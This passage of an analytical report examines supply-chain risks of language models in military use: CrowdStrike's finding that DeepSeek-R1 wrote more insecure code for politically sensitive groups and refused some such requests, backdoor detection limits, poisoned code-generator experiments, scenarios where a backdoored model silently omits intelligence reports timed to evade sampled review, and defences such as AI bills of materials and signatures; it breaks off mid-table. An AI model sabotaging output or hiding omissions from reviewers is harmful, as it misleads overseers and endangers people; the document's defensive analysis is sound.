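The best-known evidence of a less visible problem comes from CrowdStrike, an American company that sells security products. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of the raw DeepSeek-R1 weights, without the filters of DeepSeek's app. The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase, irrelevant to the task, that said who the code was for. They used 121 versions of this phrase and sent each prompt five times. Another language model scored the code for security flaws, and agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

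Without any added phrase in the prompt, 19% of R1's answers had serious flaws. Lawfare reports a rate of 16% for a Western open model in the same test. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports significant increases when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

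The higher rate for Tibet could be due to chance. CrowdStrike sent 50 tasks five times each, so 27.2% is 68 flawed answers out of 250, compared with 47 or 48 for the plain prompt. If the answers are independent, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one or two increases that large among 120 altered phrases. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the whole pattern if the increases cluster around politically sensitive groups, but CrowdStrike did not publish the rate for every phrase.

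CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this affected unrelated work. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports an earlier result that fits this explanation. Code for an Islamic State computer system had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. A model that writes worse code for any group it has learned to associate with something bad would produce this result even if nobody planned to sabotage Beijing's opponents.

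An attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's finding failed, but gersonkroiz explains in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method and that the people repeating it had no security background. In one of their experiments, 85% of the code counted as vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase, which left little room for an increase. The failure therefore casts some doubt on CrowdStrike's result but does not refute it.

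If the effect is real, it matters to armies whatever its cause, because a contractor who uses R1 to write software for Taiwan's forces could get worse code than one who uses it to write the same program for a bank.

### No demonstrated backdoor

Nobody has publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to a Rest of World report summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* notes that the security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no backdoor. No backdoor is publicly known in a major American model either. In the experimental literature, researchers put the backdoors into their own copies of models.

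This record is only mildly reassuring, because inspectors cannot fully check a model's weights. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), tests of a model's answers are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. Willison adds that developers keep their training data closed, which removes another way of checking.

### Foreign models inside other products

Chinese developers release many models under licences that let anyone modify and sell them. A start-up can fine-tune Qwen to translate radio traffic, give it a new name and sell access to a subcontractor. The subcontractor's software may go into a larger defence product, and the main contractor may see only the start-up's name. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, after a user noticed a reference to Kimi.

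A buyer who has a model's weights can look for traces of the model it was built from, such as the arrangement of layers or the list of tokens. HiddenLayer found distinctive features of this kind in DeepSeek-R1. A buyer who can only use the model over a network has much less to examine.

Some models combine work from rival states. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B by training Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on R1's answers. CrowdStrike found that it often showed stronger biases than R1. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model that was distilled from one of DeepSeek's and acknowledged the Uyghur detention camps, although the DeepSeek model denied there was any evidence of them. A buyer therefore cannot infer a derived model's behaviour from its parent's and has to test it.

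### Bans and their scope

The annual defence act that the US Congress passed in December 2025 restricts Chinese models as well as foreign cloud engineers. Section 1532 orders the Pentagon to exclude from its systems any AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it. Contractors may not use this AI to perform defence contracts, but the section doesn't stop them from using DeepSeek in unrelated commercial work. The section also addresses AI from other companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and allows waivers for purposes such as research.

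Allied rules mostly target the hosted service. In February 2025 Australia ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices. South Korea's defence ministry blocked access to DeepSeek on its computers that month. The Czech cyber security agency issued a warning against DeepSeek's products in July 2025 but exempted open models that run locally and never contact the company's servers. This exemption makes sense if the worry is data collection, but the American rule also protects against hidden behaviour.

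A ban that identifies AI by its developer leaves unclear whether it covers models derived from that developer's. A contractor that fine-tunes a DeepSeek model might claim to have developed the result, and a model trained only on DeepSeek's answers contains none of DeepSeek's weights. Contracts can close this gap by also covering base models and any models used to generate training data.

### American models in Chinese and Russian hands

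Chinese researchers have also relied on American models for military work. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a group including researchers at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model for intelligence work. They trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and called it ChatBIT. Meta said the work was unauthorised because Llama's licence prohibited military use, but it could not take back the copy the researchers already had. Within days, Meta gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

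Chinese forces now have strong models of their own. In October 2025, Reuters reported that the Chinese military had sought DeepSeek in tenders and that an autonomous support vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco used it. Research papers and tenders show interest in these systems but do not show that they work in combat.

A developer has more control over a model it hosts than over one that users can download. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft said that Sednit, the Russian hacking group behind the firmware malware found in 2018, had used OpenAI's models to research satellite communications and radar. OpenAI closed the accounts. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used a Qwen model to generate commands to run on victims' computers, and linked it with moderate confidence to the same group. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face, an American company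 that could cut off the connection, but the hackers could have downloaded the model and run it themselves.

### Country of origin as evidence

*Compositional Threat Analysis* argues that anyone who handles a model can tamper with it, so buyers should judge each file by its history and behaviour. It does not treat a model's origin as evidence of a backdoor or as a technical category of risk. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Shopifreaks' summary, says developers can train the censorship out of Chinese models and label products built on them, without a ban.

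The case for excluding models from rival states starts from the limits of testing. A government that may one day fight the buyer could order a developer to plant a backdoor, and inspectors probably could not find it. The buyer therefore has to consider who had the motive and opportunity to plant one. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, calls Chinese AI systems "a serious and growing threat" to American security.

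Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the quality of the test. If a test catches a share *s* of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a pass changes the odds of a backdoor to

odds after = odds before × (1 − *s*).

Suppose a buyer puts the risk of a backdoor at 2% for a model from a rival state and 0.2% for one from an ally. A test that catches 88% of backdoors cuts the 2% to about 0.24%, close to the risk for the untested allied model. A test that catches only 10% leaves it at 1.8%. The 2% and 0.2% are invented, but the example shows why origin matters most for well-hidden backdoors and much less for faults that tests can measure, such as weak resistance to hijacking.

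It is therefore reasonable to exclude rival states' base models from sensitive military systems, provided the buyer doesn't assume that a model is safe because it is American or allied. The Pentagon loses little by excluding them, because it can buy stronger closed models at home. A smaller ally that wants to hold the model weights itself gives up more.

The hypothetical army could accept that drawback for its intelligence assistant, since summarising reports probably doesn't require the newest model. It should ask the contractor which base model it used and which models generated any of the training data. It would still want to test Chinese models on an isolated network, because its opponents are likely to use them.

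## What a compromised model could do in military use

An army can exclude models from rival states and still install a compromised one. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a supply-chain attack on a military generative AI system. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* treats the poisoning of defence AI as a serious threat, but its examples are laboratory experiments and propaganda aimed at public chatbots. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence of safety, because an army would want to keep an attack secret and might never notice one that made a few answers wrong.

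Two attacks outside AI show what an attacker can do with access to a supplier, though not how likely an attack on an AI supplier is. In 2020 investigators found that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had put malware into updates from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the updates, which carried the company's valid signature. The hackers then chose about 100 companies and nine federal agencies to break into further. In September 2024 thousands of pagers used by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded almost simultaneously. Israel had hidden explosives in them before delivery, and the pagers had worked normally until they exploded.

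The harm from a leak, a silent error or an outage depends on what the army uses the model for.

| Use | Leak | Silent error | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence summaries | The enemy learns which of its units the army has found | A summary leaves out an important report | Analysts have to read every report themselves |
| Target nomination | The enemy learns which sites are on the list and empties them | The list includes a civilian building or omits a real target | Commanders work from an old list |
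| Operational planning | The enemy learns the time and place of an attack | The plan uses a closed route or a wrong fuel figure | The staff miss a deadline or reuse an older plan |
| Writing and defending software | An agent copies passwords or source code | New code contains a flaw, or a model ignores signs of an intruder | Programmers and network defenders work more slowly |

In all four uses, the army guards against leaks mainly through technical limits on what the model can read and where its output can go. Human review helps little, because a model can hide a short secret in normal prose. Outages are easy to notice, and staff can handle them if they have practised working without the model. Catching silent errors depends most on human checking.

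### A missing intelligence report

Suppose the hypothetical army's assistant receives 1,000 reports a day, and a backdoor makes it leave five of them out of its summaries. Reviewers choose 5% of the reports at random and check whether the assistant covered them. Each omitted report has a 95% chance of escaping the check, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

on the first day and

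1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

within ten days.

This assumes that the reviewers recognise every omission they sample, which is optimistic because a summary is supposed to leave things out. If they recognise only half, the chances fall to 12% and 72%. A reviewer who notices an omission may also take it for an ordinary mistake.

An attacker who uses the backdoor every day will therefore probably lose it within two weeks. An attacker who saves it for the day of a river crossing has a 77% chance of escaping the check, and even if reviewers find the omission, they may do so only after the troops have crossed. To have a 95% chance of finding it that day, reviewers would need to recheck about 450 reports.

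Waiting also gives staff time to grow confident in the model. Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated advice automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found more of these errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People are therefore likely to stop checking an assistant that has worked perfectly for a year. But the attacker takes a risk by waiting, because the army may replace the model or retrain it and weaken the backdoor.

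Before an important operation, the army can do better than reviewing a random sample of reports. Before a river crossing, for example, ordinary search software could find every report that mentions bridges, boats or the river. If there are 40, reviewers can read them all in less time than a random sample of 50 would take. This method fails if the important report uses unexpected words or if the officers don't know which subject matters.

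### Target nomination and trust in advice

The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports that the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces identify targets, included Claude. In such a system, a language model might write the paragraph explaining why a building belongs on the target list. If a compromised model attributes an intercepted radio message to the wrong building, an officer would have to check the original intercept to catch the mistake.

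In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested how readily future US Army officers follow wrong advice. They gave 236 West Point cadets seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they had enough information to check the advice.

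When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval: 4.4 to 12.1%). The estimate for civilians of similar age and education was 18.2%. The civilian data came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries.

The rate could be higher in a real headquarters. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer who starts from the software's nomination has no earlier judgement to compare it with. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and officers would place the same trust in a backdoored model that had passed the army's tests. The experiment did not measure whether people notice when the software leaves something out, as they would need to in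 the case of the missing report.

Kahn and colleagues also found that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of 516 trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. There were about 519 easier rounds with AI advice in total (236 × 5 × 0.44), so the 516 trials seem to include some in which cadets kept an answer that already matched the advice.

An army could copy the experiment by making officers record their own judgement before they see the software's output. It would then lose some of the speed for which armies buy such systems.

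### Operational planning

Several people use a plan, so there are more chances to catch an error in it. A logistics officer recalculates the fuel, a pilot checks the route, and a rehearsal may expose an impossible timetable. These checks are good at finding plans that cannot work but much worse at finding workable plans that suit the enemy, for example because the model always favours the northern road.

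No published experiment appears to have measured how often a military staff finds deliberate errors in a plan written with AI. The nine writers who produced an exercise order on GenAI.mil worked faster than a full staff, but a team that small has fewer people to notice a mistake.

An outage would do the most harm when military staff have to change a plan quickly. Shortly after President Trump's ban on Anthropic, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said that a model could "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator broke the supplier's terms. According to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*, the contracts he had reviewed covered commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. The government later produced no evidence in court that Anthropic could stop a model mid-operation, but a failed network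 or cloud service could still interrupt an operation.

### Writing and defending software

The most direct evidence on whether professionals notice sabotaged advice comes from programming. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) describes an experiment with 30 software developers from three companies. Ten used a code generator that the researchers had poisoned to make insecure suggestions when a request contained words such as "sql query". Another ten had no AI tool.

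| Flaw in the finished code | Poisoned code generator | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% | 11% |
| Database open to injected commands | 90% | 90% |
| Operating system open to injected commands | 70% | 20% |

The groups were small, and the database result shows that developers can write insecure code on their own. But the poisoned tool made three of the four flaws far more common. Security specialists were not reliably better at avoiding the flaws, and one said he had been too rushed to consider security.

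*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found a similar problem without any poisoning. People with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Both experiments used models that are now old, so they are better evidence about how people review code than about how often today's models write bad code. Automated scanners can find well-known flaws like the four in the table. They would have more trouble finding a planted error specific to a weapon, such as code that lets a drone accept orders from one extra address.

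Coding agents also take actions that never appear in the finished code, such as reading a file of passwords. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices approved actions this way more often than the others, so awareness alone doesn't seem to make people careful. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and military programmers may work under stricter rules.

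A compromised model that defends a network could do harm by failing to report an intrusion. If it sorts security alerts, a trigger in an intruder's traffic could make it mark that traffic as harmless. Alarms that do not pass through the model would still work, but someone would have to check them.

### When many units and allies use one model

BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that five of the six American military branches were using GenAI.mil in early 2026. Gemini on that platform checks its answers against stored Google search results, and some service members worried that these could introduce bad data. A false page among those results could affect several branches on the same day.

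When allies share a model, agreement between their assessments is also less informative. Suppose a headquarters puts the chance of an enemy attack at 50%, and each assessment is right nine times in ten. One assessment predicting an attack raises the probability to 90%, and a second, independent one raises it to almost 99%. If the second comes from an ally who used the same model on the same reports, the probability may still be only 90%, even though two governments appear to have reached the same conclusion.

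Shared use can make omissions easier to detect. If ten headquarters use the same assistant on the same 1,000 reports, each independently checks a random 5%, and they pool their results, they have about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the five omissions on the first day. The attacker can avoid this by using a trigger that appears in only one headquarters' reports.

An ally's approval of a model is limited evidence that it will work elsewhere. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, expect allies to share many models and much training data. They warn that a system approved for use in a desert may not work as well in snow.

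### Misread intentions in a crisis

Suppose two neighbouring countries are in a dispute, and one holds a large military exercise near the border. The other uses an AI intelligence assistant with a backdoor that makes it report the troops' arrival but omit every sign that they are going home. The second country calls up its reserves, and the first sees this as preparation for war. A third country that wanted the two to fight could have planted the backdoor.

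Older safeguards would help here, such as checking a second source that doesn't pass through the model or telephoning the other government. But these take time, and Boulanin (2025) warns in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* that AI may speed up operations and leave commanders less time to decide, so that they rely more on the technology. If several services fail at once during a crisis, officials may also wrongly conclude that an enemy cyberattack has begun.

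Models can make a crisis worse even when no one has sabotaged them. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) cite simulations in which commercial models often made decisions that encouraged escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. The simulations tested the models' own decisions, not those of officers who read a model's summary. Still, they suggest that investigators would struggle to tell a sabotaged recommendation from an ordinary bad one.

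### Legal review after a component changes

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. A targeting system may pass this review and later receive a new language model. Its name and screens would stay the same, but the reviewers would have tested a model that the army no longer uses.

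Persi Paoli and colleagues call for repeated legal reviews as AI systems change. An army could require a new review when the model's weights change and a shorter check when a library or filter changes, but it could hardly review the system every time a new report enters the document store. It would also have to decide whether an intelligence assistant needs a weapons review, since a summary written for general information may later support a decision to attack.

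Boulanin cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study that sets three conditions for using autonomous weapons lawfully. Users must be able to foresee the weapon's effects, control its operation, and trace what happened back to the people responsible. A backdoor undermines the first condition because tests show only the model's normal behaviour.

A compromised model also complicates responsibility. The law generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If a commander attacks a building because of a model's false summary, investigators would have to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the summary without opening the sources. They would also have to examine the roles of the official who approved the model and the contractor who supplied it, rather than simply blame the AI.

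The investigators would need to know which version of the model ran, which passages it received and what it output. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend keeping documentation and forensic evidence so that states can meet their duty to investigate possible violations. Running the same query again is a poor substitute for these records, because the model's output varies and the contractor may have replaced the model.

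### The argument for keeping commercial models out

Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal. In their paper on intelligence, surveillance and targeting, they argue that debates about AI and weapons have focused on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear uses while armies were already adopting AI to find targets.

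Builders of military and safety-critical systems normally have to document each part and who worked on it, to show that nobody compromised the development process. Khlaaf and colleagues' main security argument is that the developer of a commercial model cannot do this for text from millions of websites, or for all the people who rated the model's answers. They add that attackers can get past fine-tuning and other protections. They conclude that it may be impossible to secure commercial models well enough for military deployment, and that armed forces may need to keep military systems separate from these models.

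They also object to the personal data in commercial models because an adversary might extract it and use it to find or watch people. They acknowledge that a separate military model would still make mistakes and that an enemy could still extract data from it by studying its answers.

Some officials have had the same concern. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, as saying that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". The Navy has since had to adopt GenAI.mil, though not for combat.

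The strongest counterargument is that refusing the technology also leads to deaths and delays. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This happened before 2026 and, like other claims about Maven, provides little evidence about language models. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that AI could also help commanders judge the likely harm to civilians by combining data on blast radius, population and timing, though this benefit is still mostly a possibility.

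Existing methods also fail. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A fair comparison therefore has to count human mistakes as well as the machine's. It also has to consider that an enemy can choose when a backdoor causes a failure, which is not true of a crew's accidental mistakes.

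Boulanin thinks the risks of putting generative AI into weapons currently outweigh the benefits, and that caution would favour limiting it to non-critical functions. But he doubts the major powers would accept or trust a pause, so he recommends reducing the risk through rigorous testing and limits on a weapon's targets, area and operating time. He also points out that a military model would need people to label secret data, and that many of them would need security clearances and military expertise. This would make it slower to build the separate models that Khlaaf and colleagues want armies to consider.

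Graded use is more practical than a complete ban, but the army has to grade how each answer is used as well as the program that produced it. A model approved for office work may summarise a report, and an analyst may then copy that summary into a target file. The lack of traceability that was tolerable in a memo then becomes a serious objection. The army could require anyone who nominates a target to check and cite the original report or image, whatever software first brought it to their attention.

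## Bills of materials, signatures and provenance records

To trace a false summary back to its cause, an army needs a record of the model that generated it and of everything that went into that model. For ordinary software, a software bill of materials (SBOM) provides part of such a record. It is a machine-readable list of the packages in a program, with their versions, suppliers and licences. After the LiteLLM attack, an organisation with complete SBOMs could search them for the two malicious versions instead of inspecting every server.

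An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets to the components listed in a software bill of materials (SBOM). The joint guidance published by NCSC New Zealand recommends that organisations require and maintain both.

### What an AIBOM contains

Most AIBOMs use SPDX or CycloneDX, both of which began as SBOM formats. Organisations often choose SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, for tracking licences and origins. CycloneDX, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, is more popular for tracking vulnerabilities.

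SPDX added AI and dataset sections in version 3.0, released in April 2024. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, describe how more than 90 contributors considered 103 possible fields and adopted about three dozen. The contributors made only 11 compulsory so that people would use the format, so a valid AIBOM can leave out a great deal.

An invented entry for the hypothetical army's intelligence assistant might look like this in SPDX:

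| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| name, packageVersion | Report summariser, fourth quarter 2026 |
| suppliedBy | The fine-tuning contractor |
| descendantOf | The open-weight base model, version 2.1 |
| trainedOn | Fine-tuning set 7 |
| hyperparameter | Three passes through the data |
| limitation | Not tested on reports in other languages |
| verifiedUsing | SHA-256 hash 9f2c…41ab |
| *For fine-tuning set 7:* dataCollectionProcess | 5,000 reports from the army's archive, with analysts' summaries |
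| *For fine-tuning set 7:* dataPreprocessing | A commercial model shortened 600 summaries |

If someone later finds a backdoor in version 2.1 of the base model, the army can search its AIBOMs for every system derived from that version. The last line shows that an outside model wrote part of the training data, which could have passed on a hidden bias. However, the army's only evidence for that entry is the contractor's own statement.

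The entry also omits the assistant's filters and settings. SPDX 3.0 has no fields for configuration or deployment, although its developers have proposed some for version 3.1. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 in October 2025 and found that neither had dedicated fields for the safety of a file's loading method, changes such as adapters and lower numerical precision, or results from tests on the running model. A buyer can put this information in a comment, but software that checks AIBOMs may ignore it.

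### How complete the records are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. The tool awards 20 points for basic fields, such as the format's name and version, that were present in every file, so the scores overstate how much information the publishers provided.

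| Information | Share of AIBOMs that include it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

Nearly every AIBOM had text in its description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder. These results are partly due to the tool, which found no statement of intended use for any of the models. It's hard to believe that no publisher had written one. The study is therefore better evidence of what a buyer gets from automatically generated AIBOMs today than of what publishers disclose.

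Other tools have similar problems. At a multinational software company that Rajbahadur and colleagues describe, automated collection could fill 40% of the fields for other companies' models. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that copies settings from training records and uses a language model to write descriptive fields. The researchers, who were grading their own tool on only eight projects, rated 59% of 124 fields perfect and 32% good, but the language model's text sometimes included made-up details. The tool lets users choose the language model, and the researchers used one from DeepSeek. An American defence contractor who copied their set-up would probably break the ban on using DeepSeek's AI for Pentagon work.

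Creating the AIBOM during training is more reliable, because software can then record the files it actually reads. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a tool that does this and signs the result. The paper reports that most mainstream training platforms cannot verify which data, code or settings a developer used. It attributes the slow adoption of AIBOMs to limited awareness, immature tools and competing formats.

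### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a number, called a hash, from a file's contents. If an attacker changes even one weight in a model, its hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. But an attacker who can replace a model on a website can usually replace the hash posted next to it, so the buyer also needs to know who published the hash.

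A digital signature answers that question. The developer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. To sign a file, the developer computes

*s* = Sign(private key, H(file)),

where H is the hash function and *s* is the signature. The buyer computes the hash of the file it received and runs

Verify(public key, H(file), *s*).

A signature check succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the signer had the matching private key. The buyer must get the genuine public key from somewhere other than the website that supplied the file.

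An attestation is a signed statement about a file. For example, a training service might sign a statement that it read a base model with hash A and a dataset with hash B and produced a model with hash C. The signature protects the statement from later changes, but the statement is only as reliable as the service that made it.

*Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, which many software projects now use for signing. Developers prove their identity by logging in to an existing account. Sigstore links that identity to a signing key that is valid for only a few minutes, and records the signature in a public log. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs models this way. The tool lists the hash of every file in a model's folder and signs the list, so one signature can cover the weights, the settings and the files that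 convert text to tokens.

Some publishers sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the template, a small text file that determines how the software presents a user's question to the model. An attacker could change it without touching the signed weights. Signing the whole release and checking it whenever the model runs would stop this attack, but according to the paper, this practice is rare on open model hubs.

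Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue. No published survey appears to report what share of all public models is signed. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an older study of Hugging Face, which found that records of origin were often incomplete and rarely signed.

### From base model to deployed copy

The hypothetical army can follow its assistant through six handovers.

| Handover | Who signs what | Who checks | Substitution this catches |
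|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to the army | The developer signs all the files in the release | The army, before importing them | An altered copy on the public hub |
| Fine-tuning data to the contractor | The army signs a list with the hash of each report and summary | The training service, and later the army | Summaries that someone edits or adds after the army signs |
| Training run to finished model | The training service signs the hashes of the base model, data, code and result | The army | A different base model or dataset, or a file swapped after training |
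| Finished model to a smaller version | The contractor signs the conversion settings and the result | The army, by repeating the conversion | Weights altered during conversion |
| Approved model to the server | The army signs the version it has tested | The program that loads the model | An untested version, or a file altered on the server |
| Server to users | A chip in the server signs the hashes of the firmware and software | The army's key server | Altered firmware or a different program |

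Signing each pair of documents separately lets the army identify which pairs have changed. If a dishonest employee edits 100 of the 5,000 summaries, exactly 100 hashes change. The contractor may also change the data for good reasons, such as removing duplicates or shortening summaries. It should then keep a lineage record that links each new version to the old one and identifies the person or program that made the change. Without this record, the army would see hundreds of changed hashes and could not tell which changes the contractor had intended.

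The training attestation proves little if the contractor's staff can write it themselves. The training service should create it automatically and sign it with a key that the people who submit the job cannot access. SLSA, a graded standard for software build systems, requires this at its higher levels. The army could also run the service itself.

### Repeating a conversion

The developer's signature covers a model's original weights, but many people run a smaller, lower-precision version converted by someone else. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could repeat such conversions and get identical files. They started with the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for these smaller versions, two of which contained no model weights.

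None of the other 198 recorded enough about the computer and software settings used for the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for them. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148, so secrecy was not the main obstacle.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. They succeeded with one using only the published instructions. After adding two missing details, they reproduced seven on ordinary x86 processors. One detail was the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model. The other was a setting that controls whether the processor rounds after each operation when calculating *a* × *b* + *c*, or only once at the end. This small difference can change the stored weights.

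In Liu and Tsai's main test, forcing the processor to round twice produced identical files on both types of computer and barely affected the model's quality. The hypothetical army could therefore require its contractor to use this setting and supply the full recipe. The recipe must include the calibration file itself, because Liu and Tsai could not reproduce one exactly even from the same text.

An exact match is much stronger evidence against tampering than a close one. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights (3 million) could be mistaken for the differences between legitimate conversions. The statistical test did not detect a carefully targeted change.

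However, repeating the conversion doesn't help if the original weights are malicious. An attacker can design a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after conversion, even if no one tampers with the conversion itself. The army should therefore test the converted version as well as the original.

Cesarano and Monperrus recommend dividing the process so that buyers repeat the steps that give the same result each time and rely on attestations only for training.

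### Attestation of the machine

A server can also provide evidence about the software it is running. As the server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the firmware and of each program that loads next. The army's key server sends it a random number, and a chip in the starting server signs this number and the hashes with a key that the manufacturer installed. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old reply. If the hashes match the approved list, the key server releases the key that decrypts the model.

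Some processors and Nvidia GPUs combine this with encrypted memory, which makes it harder for a cloud administrator to read the weights or the army's reports. The army still has to trust the manufacturer, because anyone with the chip's key can forge a reply. In October 2025 researchers showed they could extract such keys from Intel server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack needs physical access to the server, so it matters most for machines that a dishonest technician could open or an enemy could capture.

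The hashes describe the software when it loads, so they cannot be used to detect later problems, such as a flipped bit in the GPU's memory or a false report added to the document store.

Cesarano and Monperrus consider hardware attestation promising for training but say it does not yet exist at the scale of the largest runs. A contractor's fine-tuning run is much smaller, so the army may be able to use attestation there first.

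### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who signed a component and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the component was sound when it was signed. The malicious SolarWinds updates had valid signatures because the attackers had got into the build system before the company signed the updates.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a training cluster and produces a backdoored model with genuine attestations. Repeating the training would not expose the attack, because the weights would differ even without tampering. An army that relies on attestations therefore has to trust the people and machines that issue them, instead of the model file itself. Attestations still help investigators, because a contractor that lies about its data leaves a signed false statement.

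A developer can sign an AIBOM that names no training data. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, developers may withhold this information because of licence terms, trade secrets or fear of being sued. Even an accurate entry may reveal little. If it names Common Crawl, for example, the buyer still doesn't know which planted comments passed the developer's filters.

The main attestation formats are designed for products that come from one source through a repeatable process. A merged model combines several parent models, and its history is only as complete as the records of its worst-documented parent. It is just as hard to find every model trained on a particular dataset. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible,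 but no system linked the dataset to all of those models. An army that discovered a poisoned dataset would have the same difficulty identifying the affected models.

Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so they have no file to hash. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and say that customers had no way to return to the earlier version. A supplier could attach a signed version number to each answer, which would help investigators later. Customers would still have to trust the supplier unless hardware attestation confirmed which weights the server had loaded.

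A thief with a developer's private key can sign malware that passes signature checks. The LiteLLM attackers similarly used stolen publishing credentials to release malware. Sigstore reduces this risk by using short-lived keys, but an attacker who controls the developer's account or build system can still obtain valid signatures. Sigstore records signatures in a public log, where the developer may notice unfamiliar entries, though probably only after some customers have installed the malware. An army that does not want to list its models in a public log would need a private one and staff to monitor it.

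When a developer discovers that its signing key has been stolen, it can tell customers to reject the key. An isolated network that receives updates once a quarter could keep accepting that key for three months. The army can reduce this risk by using a connected computer to check signatures against the latest list of withdrawn keys before it transfers any file to the isolated network.

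## Testing by the buyer and systems built to tolerate a bad component

A signature can prove that the model on a server is the one the army approved, but the army must first decide whether to approve it. How much the army can learn about the model depends on what the supplier lets it examine.

### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What the buyer can check | What the buyer still cannot know |
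|---|---|---|
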